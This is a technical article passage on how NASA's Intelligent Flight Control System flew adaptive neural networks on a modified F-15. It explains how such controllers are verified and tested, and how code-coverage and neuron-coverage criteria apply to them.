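# Simulation-based testing and coverage criteria for neural flight controllers

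## Neural flight controllers and NASA's test programmes

A flight controller is the software that moves the surfaces that steer an aircraft in response to the pilot's stick and pedals. Engineers normally fix its calculations in advance, using a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds. When a surface jams or breaks away, the model no longer matches the aircraft and the calculations go wrong. In the early 1990s NASA began to study neural networks as a remedy. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from data. In a flight controller, it can estimate how a damaged aircraft now behaves or correct the controller's commands directly. The main product of this work was the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), a programme that flew neural networks in the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter, numbered 837,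 between 1999 and 2008.

Some of these networks flew with weights fixed before take-off. Others changed their weights in flight, as often as 80 times a second, which makes them awkward to test because the controller in flight is not exactly the one the team examined on the ground.

### Control surfaces and the effect of a jam

An aircraft rotates about three axes. Pitch raises or lowers the nose, roll dips one wing, and yaw swings the nose left or right. Aircraft 837 had two stabilators, horizontal tail surfaces that each moved as a whole. They controlled pitch by moving in the same direction. When they moved in opposite directions, they helped the ailerons, on the wings, to roll the aircraft. The rudders, on the vertical fins, controlled yaw together with the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. The canards also had to move continually with the angle of attack, the angle at which the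 wing meets the air, because the aircraft was unstable with fixed canards.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues give the positions of all eight control surfaces before and after the software locked the left stabilator four degrees from trim, the setting that holds the aircraft in steady flight.

| Surface | Main use | No failure, left / right (degrees) | Left stabilator locked, left / right (degrees) |
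|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilators | Pitch, and part of roll | 3.3 / 3.4 | −0.7 / 6.4 |
| Ailerons | Roll | 0.1 / 0.5 | 5.9 / −5.2 |
| Canards | Stability, and part of yaw | −3.8 / −3.6 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Rudders | Yaw | 0.6 / −1.0 | 0.4 / −1.2 |

The right stabilator moved a further three degrees to hold the nose steady, and each aileron moved more than five and a half degrees to stop the roll caused by the lopsided tail. Manoeuvring is harder than steady flight. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that with one stabilator immobile, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a significant rolling moment. A pilot who pulls back to raise the nose therefore also rolls the aircraft, an effect engineers call cross-coupling.

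Near any one flight condition, a linear equation describes the aircraft fairly well:

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft (its rotation rates and its angles to the airflow), $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which that state changes, and $u$ is the list of surface deflections. The matrix $A$ describes how the aircraft responds to its own motion, and $B$ describes how it responds to those deflections. A jammed stabilator changes $B$, a bent wing changes $A$, and the loss of a whole movable surface changes both. The IFCS engineers imitated both kinds of change on a healthy aircraft, using software to lock a stabilator or alter how the canards followed the angle of attack.

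### The first generation: estimating what has changed

The first generation of IFCS (Gen 1) was an attempt to work out the new values of $A$ and $B$ after they had changed. Their entries depend on stability and control derivatives, such as the change in pitching moment per degree of angle of attack. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists four components, two of them neural networks.

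One was what NASA called a pre-trained neural network, whose weights did not change in use. It reproduced derivatives from wind-tunnel data. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a NASA guide to checking such software, includes a specification for it. The network took eight inputs (Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle and the positions of four kinds of surface) and produced 44 values. The specification allowed an error of at most 15 per cent in any derivative and required the average error to stay below 5 per cent.

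Because a wind-tunnel database describes an undamaged aircraft, the second component, a parameter-identification algorithm, made new estimates of the derivatives from the aircraft's measured motion. The third, called Dynamic Cell Structure, was an online-learning network, meaning that its weights change during flight. It stored a map of the differences between the wind-tunnel values and the measured ones. Each node of the map stands for a region of the data, and for a new input the program returns the value of the nearest node. Links between nodes that respond together grow stronger, while unused links weaken until the program removes them. The last component, the control algorithm, used the corrected derivatives to recalculate its feedback gains ten times a second.

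Engineers call this arrangement indirect adaptive control. As Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, draw the distinction, an indirect network estimates unknown parts of the aircraft's equations, from which a separate calculation derives the command, whereas a direct network shapes the command itself. (Anyone who goes back to the 2002 fact sheet should be careful, since it has the two labels the other way round in places.)

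### The second generation: correcting the command

Gen 2 no longer diagnosed the cause of an error between the desired and the actual response. According to NASA's summary of the design, the system is "direct" because it reduces the error regardless of its cause. It does so in four steps.

The first is a reference model, a simple formula for how a well-behaved aircraft would answer the stick. For roll it is

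$$\frac{p_{ref}}{\delta_{lat}} = \frac{K_{lat}}{\tau_r s + 1}$$

where $p_{ref}$ is the desired roll rate, $\delta_{lat}$ the sideways position of the stick, $K_{lat}$ a gain, $\tau_r$ a time constant and $s$ the Laplace operator, which stands for differentiation with respect to time. If the pilot moves the stick and holds it, the desired roll rate climbs smoothly towards $K_{lat}\delta_{lat}$ and covers about 63 per cent of the distance in the time $\tau_r$. The pitch model is similar, with a natural frequency and a damping term added. The engineers chose the constants to give Level 1 flying qualities, the best grade in the American military standard.

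The second step, dynamic inversion, runs the equation of the aircraft backwards. Given the angular acceleration $\dot{x}_c$ that the controller wants, it solves for the surface deflections:

$$u = B^{-1}(\dot{x}_c - Ax)$$

If the stored $A$ and $B$ were exact, substituting this $u$ into the aircraft's equation would give $\dot{x} = \dot{x}_c$, and the aircraft would do what the controller commanded. After a jam, the real $B$ differs from the stored one, which leaves an error. According to Bomben and colleagues, the team first used inversion on all three axes, but returned to a conventional controller for yaw when it found that inversion's built-in mixing of yaw with roll made the cross-coupling worse after an asymmetric failure.

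Error correction comes third. With $x_e = x_{ref} - x$ as the gap between the reference model and the aircraft, a standard feedback formula produces a correction $U_{dd}$:

$$U_{dd} = K_i \int x_e\,dt + K_p x_e + K_d \dot{x}_e$$

The constants $K_i$, $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the controller reacts to the accumulated error, the present error and the rate at which the error is changing. For modest errors this is enough. The neural network deals with the larger ones that designers did not foresee, and its command $U_{ad}$ enters the sum that goes to the inversion. In the form that Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues published in 2006,

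$$\dot{x}_c = \dot{x}_{ref} + U_{dd} - U_{ad}$$

There were in fact three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw. The type has the name sigma-pi because it sums ($\Sigma$) products ($\Pi$) of its inputs. In the general design the inputs fall into categories $C_1$, $C_2$, $C_3$ and so on, and a basis function $B_a$ combines them:

$$B_a = \mathrm{kron}(\mathrm{kron}(C_1, C_2), C_3)\ldots$$

The symbol kron is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every member of one list by every member of another. If $C_1$ is $(1, \alpha)$ and $C_2$ is $(1, q)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle of attack and $q$ the pitch rate, the result is $(1, q, \alpha, \alpha q)$. The last entry lets the network represent an effect that depends on both quantities together. Such lists grow fast, and a network with many weights takes longer to settle, so the team left the nested products out of the versions that flew. Those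 versions used unmultiplied inputs, with six for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. The total of 23 weighted inputs is very small compared with most neural networks. The inputs included sensor readings, which help with changes in $A$; control commands, which help with changes in $B$; and a constant, which helps when the aircraft is out of trim.

The command and the rule for changing the weights are

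$$U_{ad} = W^{T} B_a$$

$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

$$Z = K_{zi}\int x_e\,dt + K_{zp}\,x_e + K_{zd}\,\dot{x}_e$$

$W$ is the list of weights, and the superscript $T$ (transpose) means that each input is multiplied by its own weight and the products are added. $\dot{W}$ is the rate at which the weights change. $Z$, the learning signal, combines the same errors that go into $U_{dd}$, in proportions set by the learning gains $K_{zi}$, $K_{zp}$ and $K_{zd}$. The adaptation gain $G$ controls the speed of learning, and the error-modification term $L$ restrains the growth of the weights.

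If, for example, the aircraft rolls more slowly than the reference model, $Z$ is positive. If the corresponding input is also positive, the weight falls below zero and $U_{ad}$ becomes negative. The controller subtracts $U_{ad}$, so the commanded acceleration increases. The $L$ term pulls the weight back towards zero, and under a steady positive error the two effects balance when $W = -B_a/L$, however large the error is. With a larger $G$, the weights reach that balance sooner but spike and sometimes change sign on the way.

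The engineers also capped the size of each weight. They gave the learning signal a dead zone, a range of small errors in which learning stops, so that the network would not interfere with the control of a healthy aircraft. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes another protection, a monitor called the floating limiter, which restricted how far and how fast the network's commands could move. The main flight computers had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single separate processor with no backup, and a fault there could have driven a control surface hard in one direction.

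### Generation 2a

In flight, Gen 2 helped when the engineers had altered $A$ but gave disappointing results when they had jammed a stabilator. With the stabilator jammed, the aircraft was prone to pilot-induced oscillation, an unwanted oscillation that the pilot's own corrections sustain. Burken and colleagues traced the problem to the use of $U_{dd}$ as part of an input to the networks. $U_{dd}$ and $Z$ come from the same error and usually have the same sign, so the product $Z B_a$ kept pushing the weight in the same direction. A larger weight on $U_{dd}$ in effect raises the gain on the error correction. A time delay made this worse. Signals took four or five computing frames, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer, so each movement of the stick created an error that no weight could remove. The weight grew until the aircraft oscillated, and the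 oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster.

The revised controller, Generation 2a, removed $U_{dd}$ from the inputs and relied on reference commands and sensor readings. In place of a separate dead zone for every input, some of them far too wide for a damaged aircraft, it had one for each axis. Its yaw network learned from errors in sideslip. The adaptation gain also shrank during violent manoeuvres, according to

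$$\hat{G} = \frac{G}{1 + B_a^{T} R B_a}$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the reduced gain and $R$ a diagonal matrix of scaling constants, so that large inputs slow the learning down. Finally, each update began by shrinking the old weight slightly:

$$W(k) = K_{decay}\,W(k-1) + \dot{W}\,\Delta t$$

with $k$ the number of the frame, $\Delta t$ its length (0.0125 seconds) and $K_{decay}$ a constant between 0 and 1. Weights that do no useful work fade away under this rule. In rolls from one bank angle to another with the left stabilator jammed at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without any network, much the same or worse with Gen 2, and 7 with Gen 2a.

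### From the simulator to the F-15

Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, trace adaptive control to autopilot work in the early 1950s and say that research declined after the crash of an X-15, NASA's rocket plane. Neural work at NASA's Ames Research Center began in simulation. Jorgensen's 1995 talk, *Neural Networks for Flight Control*, reported a 1993 demonstration on a full-scale F-15 simulator, which showed that neural networks could speed up the prototyping of a flight control system. Online methods followed from 1994, when engineers also began preparing an F-15 to accept them.

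The first flights took place in spring 1999. In 15 of them, the fixed-weight network, which did not learn in flight, supplied derivatives to the control algorithm. NASA flew the aircraft again in 2002 to calibrate new instruments, and in 2003 it flew the Gen 1 online-learning network. According to Emami and colleagues, the controls did not make full use of the models identified in those flights, so Gen 1 never closed the loop between learning and control in flight.

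In 2002 NASA planned to fly Gen 2 in early 2004. By the design review in September 2004, the expected date had slipped to September 2005, and flights began in early 2006. The team spent much of this delay working in simulators. Emami and colleagues put the end of the second-phase flights in 2008 and the retirement of the aircraft in January 2009. By then the Gen 2a work belonged to a successor programme, the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which put more weight on controllers that engineers could understand and check.

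### Verification, validation and weights that change

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues wrote in a paper on IFCS that neural controllers are safe to use only with proper verification and validation. Verification checks that software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Mackall and colleagues summarise the two as "Build the Product Right" and "Build the Right Product". For IFCS, Burken and Larson classed as verification tests such as sending the network inputs outside their permitted range, or confirming that the software detected a fault and reverted to conventional control. Their validation covered the real computers and data links working in a closed loop, the jolt when the network disengaged, and the flights.

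A fixed-weight network fits this scheme reasonably well. Its output depends on its present inputs alone, so a tester can work out in advance what the answer should be, within a known error, and an answer obtained on the ground holds for the same inputs in the air. The tester may still miss inputs that matter. For an online-learning network there is a further difficulty, because the weights at time $T$ after engagement are

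$$W(T) = W(0) + \int_0^T \dot{W}\,dt$$

and they carry the whole history of errors up to that moment.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a single weight starts at zero, with a steady input of 0.5, an adaptation gain of 0.1 and no error modification. On one flight the pilot flies gently, the learning signal stays inside the dead zone, and the network contributes nothing. On another, the learning signal stays at 2 for ten seconds, so the weight falls by 0.1 a second to −1 and $U_{ad}$ reaches −0.5. Even if the two aircraft then have the same speed, height and stick position, their controllers will issue different commands. Structural coverage, the share of the program's statements, decisions or conditions that tests have exercised, can still be identical for both flights, because the same few lines of code update the weight.

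Bomben and colleagues describe a pilot in close formation flight, with the left stabilator locked at trim, who found that the handling improved significantly after the first 30 seconds. The recorded weights changed markedly over the same period. This was only one pilot and one kind of failure, but a test in the first 30 seconds and a repeat a minute later would have examined two different controllers. Before some of the evaluations, the team had pilots fly a "training maneuver", a set of sharp pitch inputs, to bring the weights up.

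Simulator errors also matter more when a network's weights change. If a simulated aircraft responds slightly wrongly, a fixed-weight network receives slightly wrong inputs only while the discrepancy lasts. An online-learning network also adjusts its weights in response to the discrepancy, and the altered weights continue to affect its commands afterwards. A simulated delay that is slightly too short could hide the runaway growth that affected Gen 2.

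A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible history at once. The usual method, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity resembling energy that must fall whenever the errors or the weights grow beyond some size. Burken and colleagues cite a proof of this kind that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded in the type of controller that IFCS used. But a bounded error can still be an oscillation that no pilot would accept. Burken and Larson reported that the project tried to use Lyapunov methods to verify the system it meant to fly, but the attempt was inconclusive. The team relied instead on tests and on limits to what the network could command.

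## Covering the code and covering the inputs

Structural coverage is the usual starting point for deciding what tests must cover, and civil aviation has required it for decades. It is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the network's behaviour depends mostly on the values of its weights and inputs. NASA's engineers still used it, and for the fixed-weight network they added separate tests across the input ranges.

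### Statements, decisions and conditions

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed. Decision coverage also requires every decision, such as an "if", to come out both true and false. Where a decision combines several conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, a paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues from two NASA centres, adds that tests should reach every entry and exit point of the program.

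These measures became routine in civil aviation through the DO-178B standard. Mackall and colleagues date its first version to 1980 and its revisions to 1985 and 1992. DO-178C has since replaced it, and *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) calls the new edition the main document that American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve commercial aerospace software. Both editions grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software needs all three kinds of coverage, level B needs statement and decision coverage, and level C needs only statement coverage.

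Testers working to the standard write tests from the requirements and only then measure which code the tests missed. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that missed code may implement a function nobody asked for, or may be a sign that the requirements or the tests are incomplete.

The specification for NASA's fixed-weight network contains a decision that shows how the measures differ. Before the angle of attack reaches the network, the software limits it to 20 degrees if the Mach number is at most 0.85 or the altitude is at least 25,000 feet, and to 14 degrees otherwise. In outline:

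```
if mach <= 0.85 or altitude >= 25000:
    limit = 20
else:
    limit = 14
if alpha > limit:
    alpha = limit
```

Four tests (with invented values) are enough for all three measures.

| Test | Mach | Altitude (feet) | Angle of attack in (degrees) | Correct result (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 10,000 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 10,000 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 30,000 | 16 | 16 |

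Tests 1 and 2 execute every statement, but the angle exceeds the limit in both. Test 3 uses an angle within the limit, which completes decision coverage. The altitude is low in all three tests, so a programmer could have left out the altitude condition without changing any result. Test 4 differs from test 2 only in altitude, and the result changes from 14 to 16, which completes MC/DC. If test 4 used 5 degrees instead of 16, the result would be 5 with or without the altitude condition. Coverage records which code ran, but the tester still has to pick inputs that would give a different result if the code were wrong.

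### Code without branches

The central calculation of a neural network has nothing like this to cover. In its simplest form, with two inputs, it is

$$u = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

A weighted sum of two inputs can be coded as one statement with no decisions. Suppose the weights are 0.2 and −0.5, and a tester runs the code once with inputs of 1 and 0. The output is 0.2, and that run achieves full coverage on every structural measure. If someone had mistakenly loaded 50 as the second weight, the output would still be 0.2, because the second input was zero. With both inputs at 1, the correct weights give −0.3 and the incorrect ones give 50.2.

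Larger networks repeat the same arithmetic many times. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. They conclude that a developer can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for such code, but that doing so does not indicate how well the tests have exercised the network. Their analysis applies only to networks that are trained before use and do not continue learning in operation.

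The IFCS learning code had some branches to check for dead zones and weight limits. Larson and colleagues describe separate configuration files that held the values for these checks, along with the gains. The team could replace these files without recompiling the program, and it corrected some of the faults found in formal testing this way. A new file could change how the aircraft flew even if the tests followed the same paths through the program as before.

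DO-178C has a category for files that change what software does without changing its code. The developer must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small, simple set of parameters but impossible for a large network. The F-15's gains and limits seem small and simple enough to verify this way. Its 23 learned weights were also few enough, but they kept changing in flight, so there was no final file to verify.

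### Path tests on the F-15

NASA used structural coverage. In their 2002 guide, Mackall and colleagues explain that engineers had traditionally treated a neural network as a black box, and that NASA's researchers divided the code into modules so that they could examine its internal workings. The guide calls for tests of all paths through the network code, and notes that for most software this is feasible only at unit level, where a tester runs one small module by itself. Larson and colleagues later listed path coverage of the operational flight program among the F-15 team's formal tests.

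A path is a complete route through the code, so testing all of them is more demanding than testing every statement. The rest of the fixed-weight network's input checks show how quickly the number grows. The software resets Mach number, altitude, and the stabilator, aileron and canard positions whenever they leave their permitted ranges, so each can be too low, acceptable or too high. Sideslip and rudder position, whose signs the software removes first, have only an upper limit. That makes

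$$3^5 \times 2^2 = 972$$

paths, before anyone counts the angle of attack. Yet two runs, one with the values too low and one with them too high, would execute all of these reset statements. Testing the limits of one input by itself takes at most three runs, which is why the unit level is the sensible place for path tests.

Such tests can find a mistyped limit or a reversed comparison if the tester checks each result against the specification. They also suit the logic around the network. In one configuration of the F-15, the software returned to conventional control if the angle of attack left the range from −4 to 12 degrees, the Mach number left the range from 0.55 to 0.95, or any of several other quantities passed its limit. An error in one of these branches could have left the network engaged when it should have been off, however well the network behaved.

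Tools can find some mistakes without running the program. Among these mistakes, Jacklin and colleagues list variables used before they have a value, references beyond the end of an array, wrong arguments in subroutine calls, and code that no input can reach. One such tool, CGS, checked hundreds of thousands of lines of spacecraft code in less than half an hour.

The F-15 team also had to check that the program still did the same calculation after each translation. Its engineers drew the network as a diagram in Simulink, a design tool, which generated C code. They then wrote more C by hand to connect that code to the aircraft. According to Larson and colleagues, the developer supplied a set of inputs and expected outputs, and the team ran these tests in Simulink, then in C on an ordinary computer, and finally on the flight processor with simulated data links. The last comparison could never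 match exactly because the data link carried 64-bit numbers in 16 bits, so the engineers had to accept a tolerance. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, so a signal covering 360 degrees would move in steps of about 0.005 degrees.

All of these checks compare the program with its design. If the design gives a poor command for some combination of weights and inputs, a program that correctly implements it will too. Arithmetic without branches can also fail for particular values, as in the numerical fault described below under combinations of parameters.

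### The inputs of the fixed-weight network

The engineers could specify a range for every input to the fixed-weight network and obtain a reference answer for any point within those ranges. The network's envelope ran from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and from Mach 0.2 to Mach 1.6. The training data included sideslip up to 10 degrees and control surface deflections up to their limits, except that positive canard deflections stopped at 5 degrees because the F-15 never scheduled them beyond that. The envelope excluded landing and thrust vectoring (steering the engine exhaust).

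The designers divided the job among small sub-networks, each using three to five of the eight inputs, which made thorough sampling possible. Ten values of each of eight inputs make 100 million combinations, whereas ten values of each of five make 100,000. The specification called for 34 training sets of between about 500 and 100,000 records each. The designers had to assume that the inputs omitted from each sub-network did not matter. If a coefficient depended on an omitted input, neither the training data nor a test set with the same columns would reveal it.

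Mackall and colleagues give a rule for the size of a training set. They print it as $N < W/e$, where $N$ is the number of training records, $W$ the number of weights and $e$ the permitted error as a fraction. The inequality points the wrong way, since their own example asks for 100 times as many records as weights for an error of 1 per cent. The sense must be

$$N \geq \frac{W}{e}$$

A network with five inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output has 60 weights, leaving aside the constant terms: 50 into the hidden neurons and ten out of them. It would need 60/0.05, or 1,200, records for a 5 per cent error and 6,000 for 1 per cent. By the same rule, the smallest NASA sets, with about 500 records, could support only 25 weights at 5 per cent. The rule sets only a minimum number of records, which could be met with 6,000 records all at Mach 0.2, so the guide also requires the data to cover the whole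 domain. Mackall and colleagues also warn that a low average error does not show that the network fits well everywhere.

Some sub-networks had large errors in certain regions, or would have had to be too big to handle them, so the engineers reduced the envelope to exclude those regions. They defined two smaller envelopes by angle of attack. The limits of 20 and 14 degrees in the earlier example kept the inputs within such bounds. If the aircraft flew at Mach 1.2 and 10,000 feet with an angle of attack of 18 degrees, the network would receive 14 and return the coefficients for 14, and no test inside the envelope would count that as an error.

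The guide calls for tests between the training points, to check that the output has no unexpected jumps, and along the whole boundary (or a sufficient sample of it) instead of only at corners and midpoints. For example, at 5,000 feet, the same angle-of-attack limits should be 20 degrees at the Mach 0.2 corner of the envelope and 14 degrees at both the Mach 0.9 midpoint and the Mach 1.6 corner. If a programmer had typed 0.75 instead of 0.85 as the Mach number where the limit drops, tests at these three points would still pass. Only a test between Mach 0.75 and 0.85, at an angle above 14 degrees, would find the mistake. Even with the correct code, the value that reaches the network jumps from 18 to 14 degrees when an aircraft flying below 25,000 feet at an angle of attack of 18 degrees accelerates through Mach 0.85.

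Mackall and colleagues give the same advice about boundaries for Dynamic Cell Structure, the first generation's online-learning network. Its output jumps whenever a different node becomes the nearest. If two nodes were at 2 and 6 degrees, with values of 0.1 and 0.5, the output would be 0.1 at 3.9 degrees and 0.5 at 4.1. Tests at the nodes would not reveal this jump. Because learning moves the nodes, a boundary tested on the ground may be somewhere else in flight.

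Inputs with very different scales can also mislead a tester. Altitude runs into the tens of thousands, while Mach number stays below 2. Mackall and colleagues caution that with badly scaled numbers, the computed training error may round to zero when the true error is not zero, making the network appear to have learned perfectly.

### Checking the sample tables

The guide prints part of a training set and part of a test set for one stability coefficient, labelled CZ2. All the rows are for Mach 0.2. In the training rows for an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the coefficient is 0.000371 at 2 degrees of sideslip and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test row for 3.5 degrees, halfway between, has 0.00065. The average of the two training values is

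$$\frac{0.000371 + 0.00093}{2} = 0.0006505$$

which is the test value to within rounding. Most of the other rows follow the same pattern. At an angle of attack of −4 degrees, each test point lies midway between two training points. At −3 degrees there are no training rows, so each test point lies in the middle of four, two at −4 degrees and two at −2. The table below compares the averages with the printed test values, in millionths.

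| Angle of attack (degrees) | Sideslip (degrees) | Average of neighbouring training values | Printed test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 185.5 | 185 |
| −4 | 3.5 | 650.5 | 650 |
| −4 | 6.25 | −414 | −415 |
| −4 | 8.75 | −3,101.5 | −3,103 |
| −4 | 11.25 | −5,105.5 | −5,108 |
| −4 | 13.75 | −6,426.5 | −6,430 |
| −4 | 17.5 | −6,074.5 | −6,080 |
| −3 | 1 | 288 | 287 |
| −3 | 3.5 | 1,010 | 1,006 |
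| −3 | 6.25 | 819 | 812 |
| −3 | 8.75 | −428 | −440 |
| −3 | 11.25 | −758 | −775 |
| −3 | 13.75 | −170 | −193 |

The test values are very nearly straight-line interpolations between the training values. The printed values are always slightly lower than exact interpolation would give, and the gap generally grows with sideslip, so rounding alone does not explain it. The largest gap is 23 millionths, while the training values shown run from −7,087 to 7,335.

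A network that passes this test moves smoothly from one known point to the next. This is worth checking because a network with too many weights can match every training point and still swing wildly between them. But the test doesn't show whether the aerodynamic data are correct. Suppose the true coefficient at 7.5 degrees of sideslip and −4 degrees angle of attack were −1,000 millionths, while the database had −1,758. The test values at 6.25 and 8.75 degrees would each be off by 379 millionths, half the database error, and a network that reproduced the mistake would pass. The guide calls for test data independent of the training data. These test points differ from the training points, but they come from the same description of the aircraft. An independent check would need measurements from flight.

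The permitted errors are also larger than they look. One passage of the specification gives the limits, 15 per cent for the largest error and 5 per cent for the average, as percentages of the variable's range. The printed training values span 14,422 millionths, so the limits are 2,163 and 721 millionths. At 3.5 degrees the correct value is 650 millionths. If the network returned zero there, the error would be below both limits. If it returned −650, which has the wrong sign, the error would still be within the 15 per cent limit. The full database covers more conditions and cannot have a smaller range, so the real limits were at least this large.

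Whether such an error matters depends on the controller. The specification therefore required engineers to double and halve three of the main derivatives and check that the aircraft still flew acceptably and kept its stability margins. It also required them to disturb all eight network inputs at two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. For instance, they had to change the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps. Varying one input at a time in the specified steps gives 120 disturbed cases at each condition. These tests are a better guide to safety than the percentage limits, but two flight conditions are a small sample of an envelope that extends from 5,000 to 50,000 feet.

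(An oddity of the sample tables is that they go up to 20 degrees of sideslip, while the specification resets anything above 10 degrees to 10. Under that specification, the rows for 11.25, 13.75 and 17.5 degrees test inputs that the network could never receive.)

### Neuron coverage

The input ranges of a flight controller are known and few in number. A network that classifies photographs may have hundreds of thousands of inputs, one or more for each dot in the picture, and nobody can sample them on a grid. In 2017 a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, which treats each neuron of a network rather like a statement in a program. A test covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. For a set of tests $S$ and a network with $M$ neurons,

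$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with } a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \text{ in } S}{M}$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for the input $x$ and $t$ is the threshold, for example 0.5. If a network has ten neurons and the tests push seven of them above the threshold at least once, coverage is 70 per cent. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the reasoning behind such measures: the more of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised, the less likely it is that a fault remains undetected.

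Later versions measure coverage in finer detail. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another adapts MC/DC by treating features in one layer as conditions and features in the next as decisions. Surprise coverage measures how much the pattern of neuron outputs for each test differs from the patterns in the training data, and is higher when the tests range from very familiar to very unusual.

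The evidence that neuron coverage predicts faults is weak. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes 19 empirical studies. In 2019 Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of misclassification on natural inputs. They attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests largely to the way researchers had generated them, by altering inputs to mislead the network. Test set size also confounds the relationship, since larger sets tend to cover more neurons and find more faults. In 2024 Yan and colleagues compared sets of equal size with different proportions of deliberately misleading inputs. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but the measures based on neuron outputs did not.

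A 2020 study by Dong and colleagues found only a weak relation between coverage and robustness, meaning a network's resistance to small changes in its inputs. The most recent study in the survey, by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, found that some coverage measures correlated with errors, but not reliably across datasets and test-set sizes. Most of this work concerns image recognition, so it does not establish whether neuron coverage would work for a flight controller, but it does remove the main reason to expect that it would.

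Some attempts to improve on neuron coverage also have a problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a coverage measure should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum, so that the tester knows when to stop. The paper examines NLC, a leading measure that uses no thresholds and is based instead on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, bring it down to 62.5, although the tester has removed nothing. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Running the +5 and −5 tests first gives a final score of 62.5, while running them last gives 100. In experiments, the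 order of the tests lowered the score by as much as 10.42 per cent. Simple neuron coverage avoids this problem because it uses a threshold, but that does not make it any better at predicting faults.

Neuron coverage would have been easy to calculate for the fixed-weight network and might have shown, for example, that some hidden neurons stayed at one extreme of their range throughout the tests. But each sub-network has only three to five inputs, so a fine grid covers the input ranges directly, and an aeronautical engineer can interpret the results.

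### Coverage for a small network that learns in flight

The second-generation IFCS networks have no hidden layer, so the only neurons to cover are the three outputs, for roll, pitch and yaw. A single manoeuvre that used the stick and pedals together could push all three above a threshold and give 100 per cent neuron coverage.

Dividing each output's range into sections would be more demanding, but the usual method takes those ranges from training data, and these networks had no training set. More importantly, the same output can come from different weights. An input of 0.5 with a weight of 2 gives 1, and so does an input of 2 with a weight of 0.5. If each input rises by 0.1, the first output rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.05. A measure that records only the output would count these as the same case, although the first controller is four times as sensitive as the second.

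Guo and colleagues' 2023 tool, FalsifyAI, is a closer fit because it is designed for neural controllers that run continuously. One of its measures counts the neurons that become active at any moment in a period, and another counts those that stay active for a set length of time. This distinction matters on an aircraft, where a brief command may be harmless and a sustained one may not. But both measures still describe the network's output and don't track how its weights had changed.

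A coverage measure for these networks would have to include the weights. The F-15 engineers had capped each weight, so a tester could divide each permitted range into, say, ten sections and count how many of the 230 sections the simulations had reached. This count would have a maximum and would never fall as the tester added tests. It would be independent of the order of the tests only if the tester reset the weights before every run, because otherwise each test would start with the weights left by the previous one. Resetting also makes the tests repeatable. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, contrast the deterministic behaviour of fixed networks with online learning, which in their view requires verification during operation. Jacklin and colleagues point out that learning software is also deterministic if it starts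 from the same conditions and receives the same inputs. In flight, however, a pilot may engage the network at any moment, and the inputs will not repeat.

Counting sections one weight at a time would miss combinations. With only three sections for each weight (negative, near zero and positive), 23 weights have $3^{23}$ combinations, or about 94 billion. Many of them probably never occur, since the weights for one axis all change in response to the same learning signal, but the tester would not know which. A high score could also result from poor control. When the early second-generation controller made the aircraft oscillate, its weights grew rapidly, and a run like that would pass through many sections that a well-behaved controller might never reach. The score would be useful mainly for finding gaps, such as a weight that stayed positive in every simulation but became negative in flight.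 The F-15 team could have looked for such gaps on the control-room display that Larson and colleagues describe, which showed the weights for each axis as numbers and moving charts while the aircraft flew.

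## Choosing simulators and checking them against flight

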